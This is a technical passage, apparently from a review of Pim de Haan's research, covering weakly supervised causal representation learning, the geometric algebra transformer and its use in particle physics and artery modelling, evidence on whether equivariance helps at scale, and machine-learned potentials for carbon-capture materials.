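On standard benchmarks the advantage was much smaller. Across seven datasets of molecules, proteins and film collaborations, GCN² came first on one, second on four, fifth on one and eleventh on the protein data. Its winning margin, 83.00% against 82.23%, is well within the variation between test runs. GCN² does not have separate weights for different neighbourhoods, so these results provide little evidence about them. De Haan and colleagues tested such weights only on handwritten digits projected onto an icosahedron, a solid with 20 identical faces. The natural network classified 98.82% correctly and an ordinary graph network 96.17%, and rotating or mirroring the solid changed neither figure.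 An icosahedron is about as regular as a graph can be, so the theory remained largely untested on the case that motivated it, a graph whose symmetries vary from place to place.

### Recovering causes from pairs of images

De Haan's 2019 method for imitation learning needed separate, meaningful variables, which a camera does not provide. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022), Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues try to find such variables, and the causal links between them, in images. Single images are not enough, because models with different variables can produce the same images.

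The 2022 paper uses pairs of images taken before and after an intervention on an unknown variable, with no labels for the variables or the interventions. In one of its datasets, a robot arm presses touch-sensitive lights, and some lights make others more likely to come on. If the intervention changes one light, the lights that depend on it may change too. All other random influences stay the same, so the second image shows what the same scene would have looked like with that one change.

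Brehmer and colleagues prove that two models produce the same distribution of image pairs if and only if they are equivalent. Equivalent models may order their variables differently and measure each one on a different scale, but they agree on everything else, including which variable causes which. In the paper's example, one model of a row of falling stones records whether each stone is standing, counting from the front, and an equivalent model records whether each has fallen, counting from the back.

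The proof requires "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes and give it a new random value. Suppose the true variables are the arm's position *a* and a light's brightness *b*, and a rival model uses *a* and *a* + *b* instead. An intervention on the light replaces *b* with a value unrelated to anything before it. In the rival model, the new value of *a* + *b* still depends on the arm's old position, so it can't be the result of a perfect intervention. The pairs therefore rule out the rival model, although it could describe any single image equally well.

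The theorem has other demanding assumptions. The variables must be real-valued, with no causal loops among them, and each image must determine all their values. Each intervention may target at most one variable, and the dataset must include interventions on every variable.

Brehmer and colleagues learn such a model with an auto-encoder. Their first version learned the causal graph explicitly and tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, because the graph and the variables are each hard to find without the other. The version they recommend learns how each variable responds to all the random influences, and they derive the graph from those responses afterwards.

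On the robot images, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the true variables, and it recovered the causal graph without error. A similar auto-encoder that assumed independent variables identified the interventions equally well but scored 0.34, and its graph was off by five edges. On rendered scenes with three variables, the scores were closer, at 0.99 and 0.82. None of the methods it was compared with had been designed for causal variables, so the large gaps are not very surprising.

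The method had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, like a brake light, because the theorem does not cover such variables. Accuracy also fell in systems with more than about ten variables, even on simple synthetic data. Brehmer and colleagues admit that the setting is "currently far from practical", partly because real video rarely shows a scene before and after one clean intervention.

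In the abstract of *Machine learning with generalised symmetries*, de Haan describes this result in terms of a groupoid of equivalent models. The objects are causal models, and an arrow is a reordering and rescaling of the variables that turns one model into another. Swapping the names of two variables turns a model in which variable 1 causes variable 2 into one in which 2 causes 1. A groupoid fits better than a group because these two models are different objects. No arrow leads from either of them to a model in which the variables are independent. The theorem means that ideal data can identify a model only up to such a reordering and rescaling.

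Here the groupoid describes what remains unknown after learning, whereas in the graph paper it restricts how one can design a network.

### The thesis and its reception

The first part of the thesis covers groups and the second covers groupoids. The first part starts with the mesh networks, followed by transformers based on geometric algebra and samplers for quantum systems. The second part starts with causal models and then develops what de Haan calls "natural deep learning", in which natural transformations replace equivariant maps. It analyses these transformations in general terms, applies them to graphs, and ends by combining groupoids with message passing in a way that covers many earlier methods.

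De Haan worked on graphs before causal models, and the causal chapter carries out some of his original plan to connect symmetry with causality.

The clearest recognition of the thesis outside Amsterdam so far comes from *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Astwood, 2026). Astwood, a mathematician at the University of Manitoba, credits the thesis with much of the general theory of groupoid-equivariant networks, and extends the theory to smooth groupoids of the kind that occur in physics. He also notes that applications "have only just begun to emerge". This is strong recognition, but it comes from a single paper in a field that is still very small.

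Astwood also says that Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, generalized de Haan's approach. Maruyama keeps the naturality condition but drops the requirement that arrows be reversible. This allows for hierarchies, where every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, and for processes that erase information. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, his networks can approximate any continuous map that satisfies naturality, though the proof doesn't show that training will find a suitable network.

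In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for "categorical deep learning". They consider group-based design too narrow because many computations are irreversible. A route planner, for example, discards the longer routes, which cannot be reconstructed from its answer. They cite de Haan's mesh networks as a success of the group-based approach and his graph paper as evidence that it is too restrictive. Their theory uses more general algebra from computer science and also describes lists, trees and recurrent networks. They point out that their definition of equivariance agrees with de Haan's for actions on a single object, whether reversible or irreversible.

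Groupoids address only part of this objection. They allow symmetries that differ from place to place, but every arrow in a groupoid can be reversed, so they still don't cover the route planner. Gavranović and colleagues also complain that the usefulness of group-based design depends on how easily its equations can be solved. De Haan's graph paper supports this, since he and his co-authors solved the equations directly for the icosahedron but used a message network to avoid solving them on irregular graphs.

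## Geometric algebra transformers and applications in physics and materials

De Haan's networks for meshes and graphs each handle one kind of data. A program that plans a robot arm's movements needs several kinds, including the positions of blocks, the directions they face, the plane of the table and the motion of the gripper. When the whole scene moves, each kind changes by its own rule. For example, sliding everything a metre east shifts every position by a metre but leaves every direction unchanged. *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) describes GATr, a network that stores all these kinds of data in one format and is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. GATr is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

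### Points, planes and motions in one format

The format comes from geometric algebra, a number system in which points, planes and motions can be multiplied together. GATr's version starts from four basic elements. *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ stand for the directions of space, and *e*₀ lets the algebra represent positions. Each of the first three squares to 1, *e*₀ squares to 0, and swapping two different adjacent elements flips the sign, so *e*₁*e*₂ = −*e*₂*e*₁. Repeated elements in a product can therefore be moved next to each other and replaced by their square, 1 or 0, which leaves only 16 different products, from the plain number 1 to *e*₀*e*₁*e*₂*e*₃. An element of the algebra, called a multivector, is a list of 16 coefficients for these products.

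Single basic elements describe planes, products of two describe lines, and products of three describe points. The point (*x*, *y*, *z*) is

*x* *e*₀*e*₃*e*₂ + *y* *e*₀*e*₁*e*₃ + *z* *e*₀*e*₂*e*₁ + *e*₁*e*₂*e*₃

A motion is a multivector too. A shift of 3 units in the first direction is *u* = 1 − 1.5 *e*₀*e*₁, and its inverse is *u*⁻¹ = 1 + 1.5 *e*₀*e*₁. To move an object *P*, the computer calculates *u* *P* *u*⁻¹.

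The point (2, 0, 0) is written 2 *e*₀*e*₃*e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂*e*₃. Multiplying it by *u* on the left gives 3.5 *e*₀*e*₃*e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂*e*₃. The extra 1.5 comes from multiplying *e*₀*e*₁ by *e*₁*e*₂*e*₃, where the two *e*₁ cancel. The product of *e*₀*e*₁ with the other term contains *e*₀ twice, so it is zero. Multiplying by *u*⁻¹ on the right adds another 1.5, giving 5 *e*₀*e*₃*e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂*e*₃, the point (5, 0, 0). The same calculation turns the plane *x* = 2, written *e*₁ − 2*e*₀, into *e*₁ − 5*e*₀, the plane *x* = 5. Rotations work the same way with a different *u*, so the network needs only one rule to move any object.

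Each layer has to respect this rule. An unrestricted linear map from 16 numbers to 16 numbers has 256 weights, but Brehmer and colleagues prove that an equivariant one has only nine. For example, a layer can rescale all the coefficients of a point together, but it can't change *x* alone.

Linear layers cannot combine two objects, so GATr also multiplies multivectors. The product is equivariant because the inner *u*⁻¹*u* in (*u* *x* *u*⁻¹)(*u* *y* *u*⁻¹) cancels, leaving *u* *xy* *u*⁻¹. But *e*₀ squares to 0, so products alone lose information about positions and cannot yield the distance between two points. GATr therefore has a second operation, the join, which can, for instance, construct the line through two points.

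The last component is attention. For each item, such as a planet or a point on a mesh, a transformer calculates a weight for every other item and takes a weighted average of their features. The average is equivariant if the weights don't change when the scene moves. GATr calculates its weights from inner products that stay the same under such movements. For two points, one of these inner products is proportional to minus their squared distance. The inner products also work with the fast software written for ordinary transformers. GATr could process tens of thousands of items, while two earlier equivariant networks ran out of memory at about a hundredth of that size.

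### Arteries, planets and robot arms

The most realistic test of GATr was to predict how strongly flowing blood drags on the artery wall. This drag helps to predict aneurysms, but simulating the flow in a single artery can take many hours. Julian Suk, de Haan and others had published a dataset of simulated arteries and trained networks, including de Haan's gauge-equivariant mesh network, to predict the drag from the artery's shape alone. GATr was trained on 1,600 of these arteries, each a mesh of about 7,000 points. The table gives the mean error, first with the arteries in random orientations and then with all of them aligned so that blood flows the same way.

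| Network | Random orientations | Same orientation |
|---|---|---|
| GATr | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Gauge-equivariant mesh network | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary transformer | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| PointNet++ (not equivariant) | 12.3% | 8.6% |

Aligning the arteries removed most of GATr's lead over the ordinary transformer. Brehmer and colleagues point out that alignment is only feasible for fairly straight arteries. They expect GATr to outperform the ordinary transformer on branching arteries, but they did not test it on any.

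In a simulated robot task, a planner that used GATr to stack four blocks scored 74.8 out of 100, compared with 69.8 for the same planner with an ordinary transformer and 57.7 for an earlier planner called Diffuser. With only 1% of the 11,000 demonstrations, the GATr planner matched what the other two achieved with all of them. On simulated planets, two other equivariant networks reached the same error as GATr but needed more examples. When the researchers moved the whole planetary system to a region outside the training data, a kind of shift the designers had foreseen, the equivariant networks predicted as well as before and the ordinary ones failed.

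In *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal*, de Haan, Cohen and Brehmer (2023) compared GATr's projective algebra with the Euclidean and conformal algebras. The Euclidean algebra has no *e*₀ and only 8 coefficients. It can't represent positions, so the network has to measure everything from the centre of the data. The conformal algebra has 32 coefficients, and the inner product of two points gives their distance directly. On the arteries, the error was 6.2% with the Euclidean algebra and 5.5% with both the conformal and projective algebras. Without the join and the distance term, the projective version's error was 7.2%. De Haan and colleagues proved that attention in this reduced version cannot depend on where points are.

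The conformal version is more elegant, but its training was less stable and needed higher numerical precision. The Euclidean one used the least memory but overfitted sooner. These results give little reason to abandon the original design unless memory is limited. Later work has mostly changed other parts of it. For example, *LaB-GATr* (2024) adapts GATr to very large biomedical meshes.

### Particle physics and quantum fields

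At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), particles travel at almost the speed of light, and the laws that govern them are the same for observers who move at different speeds. These observers measure different values for a particle's energy *E* and momentum *p*. In suitable units, a particle that has energy 5 and momentum 3 for one observer has energy 4 and momentum 0 for an observer who travels along with it, but *E*² − *p*² is 16 for both. Physicists call these changes of viewpoint, together with rotations, Lorentz transformations.

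In *Lorentz-Equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformers for High-Energy Physics*, Spinner, Bresó, de Haan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt GATr for Lorentz symmetry and called the result L-GATr. Its basic element for time squares to 1, and the three for space square to −1. In one test, L-GATr generated simulated collisions, and a second network was trained to tell them from the reference data. The second network scored between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 means guessing, compared with 0.58 to 0.85 on collisions generated by two ordinary networks.

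Another test was top tagging, which means deciding whether a spray of particles, or jet, came from a top quark. Here the symmetry is not exact, because the proton beams run in a fixed direction and the detector stands still. L-GATr therefore receives the directions of the beam and of time as extra inputs, which it can use or ignore. Brehmer, Bresó and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of these inputs in *A Lorentz-Equivariant Transformer for All of the LHC*. When set to accept 30% of true top jets, the network also let through one in 2,240 other jets with the extra inputs and one in 1,494 without them. Enforcing a symmetry that the data only partly have would thus have reduced the network's rejection power by a third. PELICAN, an earlier Lorentz-equivariant network, performed about as well as L-GATr with the extra inputs, letting through one in 2,250.

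De Haan also used symmetry to draw random samples in a 2023 paper with Mathis Gerdes and others on lattice quantum field theories. A quantum field has a value at every point of space and time. To calculate with it, physicists replace space and time with a grid and average over many random configurations of values, each drawn according to its probability in the theory. Drawing them is difficult because neighbouring values depend on each other. In a "continuous flow", a neural network gradually transforms simple noise into a configuration. If shifting a configuration along the grid does not change its probability in the theory, an equivariant flow can guarantee the same for its samples. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) lists this work among studies in which equivariance improved performance, data efficiency or robustness.

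### Could an ordinary network learn the symmetry itself?

The main objection to all these designs is that they may be unnecessary. An engineer can rotate each training example at random (data augmentation) and let a large ordinary network learn that orientation doesn't matter. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, takes this approach, as does a 2023 model that generates the shapes of molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers of both found no benefit from equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) had already reported that how equivariant a network becomes can depend more on its size, training data or training method than on its architecture.

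De Haan's own work on jets provides some of the best evidence for the objection. In the September 2025 version of the LHC paper, Brehmer and colleagues compare L-GATr with ParT and MIParT, two transformers that are not Lorentz-equivariant but do receive hand-designed features for pairs of particles. After pretraining on up to 100 million other jets, ParT let through one background jet in 2,766 and MIParT one in 2,789. Both did better than L-GATr without pretraining, which let through one in 2,240. Pretrained L-GATr let through one in 2,894, but its lead was well within the variation between runs. In this comparison, pretraining on a large dataset made up for the missing symmetry, and building in the symmetry as well added little.

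L-GATr still had an advantage in sorting the 100 million jets into ten classes. It classified 86.6% correctly, compared with 86.1% for the other two. With only 10 million jets it reached 85.9%, almost the same result with a tenth of the data.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network receives the scene at two moments and predicts where the objects will be at a third. The simulator can produce almost unlimited data, and the symmetry is exact as long as the direction of gravity rotates with the scene. Brehmer's team trained GATr and an ordinary transformer of similar structure, and measured data efficiency and compute efficiency separately.

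To test data efficiency, they fixed the computing budget at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, GATr performed far better than the plain transformer. But data augmentation closed the gap when the transformer could train on the same examples thousands of times, each time in new orientations, so the objection is right about data efficiency.

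Compute efficiency is about how low the error gets for a given number of operations when data are plentiful. Augmentation makes no difference in that case, since the network never sees an example twice. With *C* for the number of operations, the best achievable errors followed

ordinary transformer: 1.03 / *C*^0.268

GATr: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

GATr's error was about half the transformer's at computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the largest tested. According to the formula, the transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. One possible reason is that an equivariant network can represent only functions with the right symmetry, whereas training an ordinary network also has to rule out functions without it.

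The budgets count theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. GATr's software used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel most of a 13-fold advantage until someone improves the software. GATr's lead also may not last, because the transformer's error falls slightly faster as the budget grows, and the two curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations. But that estimate extrapolates by a factor of 100 million, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never meet.

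The same four researchers had developed GATr. They tested one problem and two types of network, and they say they cannot settle the question. Their result refutes the strong form of the objection, that symmetry is useful only when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that an equivariant AlphaFold would have been better or taken less compute to train.

Researchers who model the forces between atoms were still pursuing both unconstrained and equivariant approaches in 2026. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) cites "Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials" (2026) and EquiformerV3, a new equivariant transformer.

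### Materials for carbon capture

De Haan's work at CuspAI belongs to this field, where training data take a lot of computation to produce. The candidate materials for taking CO2 out of the air are metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Chemists can use density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, to estimate how strongly a framework binds a gas, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. An interatomic potential is a much faster substitute, a network trained on DFT results to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom.

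In *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2023) published 38 million DFT calculations for CO2 and water in about 8,400 frameworks. De Haan is one of 16 co-authors of its successor, Open DAC 2025, which has nearly 60 million calculations for about 15,000 frameworks. The newer dataset adds nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air and compete with CO2 for space. It also adds thousands of frameworks with amine groups, which can strengthen the binding of CO2, and 460 artificial frameworks from a generative model that CuspAI developed.

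The 2025 dataset also corrects an error in the binding energies, which chemists calculate by comparing the energy of the framework with and without the gas. Suppose the total energy falls by 0.5 electronvolts (eV) when a molecule enters, but 0.2 eV of this comes from the framework settling into a lower-energy shape that it would keep after the molecule left. The true binding energy is then only 0.3 eV. Sriram and colleagues therefore removed the gas from each structure, let the framework settle again and used the lowest energy they found as the reference. Typical binding energies became weaker by more than 0.1 eV, which is a large correction because most of those in the dataset are below 0.5 eV.

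All the potentials they trained on the new data are equivariant to rotations, though none is GATr. The best had an average error of 0.077 eV in the binding energy, half the 0.155 eV of the best model from 2023. Frameworks that bend when gas enters remain difficult to predict. In a separate test on 59 frameworks, that same model predicted worse than guessing the average. A version trained without the frameworks that had failed structural checks did better, but it also did poorly at identifying which frameworks would deform strongly.

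Sriram and colleagues also compared predictions of gas uptake at low pressure with laboratory measurements on a few well-known frameworks. For CO2, their models were more accurate than a classical formula for the forces. The most accurate was a version of *UMA* (2025), a family of general-purpose models for atoms, and it had been trained on only part of the dataset. For nitrogen, the model with the lowest error on binding energies did worse than the classical formula. A model with a low error on DFT data may therefore still make poor predictions about a real material.

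BLIPs, de Haan's 2025 paper with Dario Coscia and Max Welling, offers a way to tell when a potential's prediction is unreliable. An ordinary network has a fixed value θ for each weight. Coscia and colleagues replace it with a random value that has mean θ and variance αθ², where a small extra network sets α for each input. For a weight of 2, an α of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.2, and an α of 0.25 gives a standard deviation of 1. If predictions differ widely when the potential is run several times with different random weights, a chemist knows to run a DFT calculation and can add the result to the training data.

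BLIP works for networks with or without built-in symmetry. In the first test, on a system of interacting bodies, it lowered the mean squared error by 24% for the ordinary network and 13% for the equivariant one. The equivariant network without BLIP was more accurate than the ordinary network with it. The usual alternative is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement measures the uncertainty. An ensemble of equivariant networks did slightly better than BLIP in both accuracy and uncertainty estimation, but it requires training and storing every member, which is rarely practical for the largest potentials.
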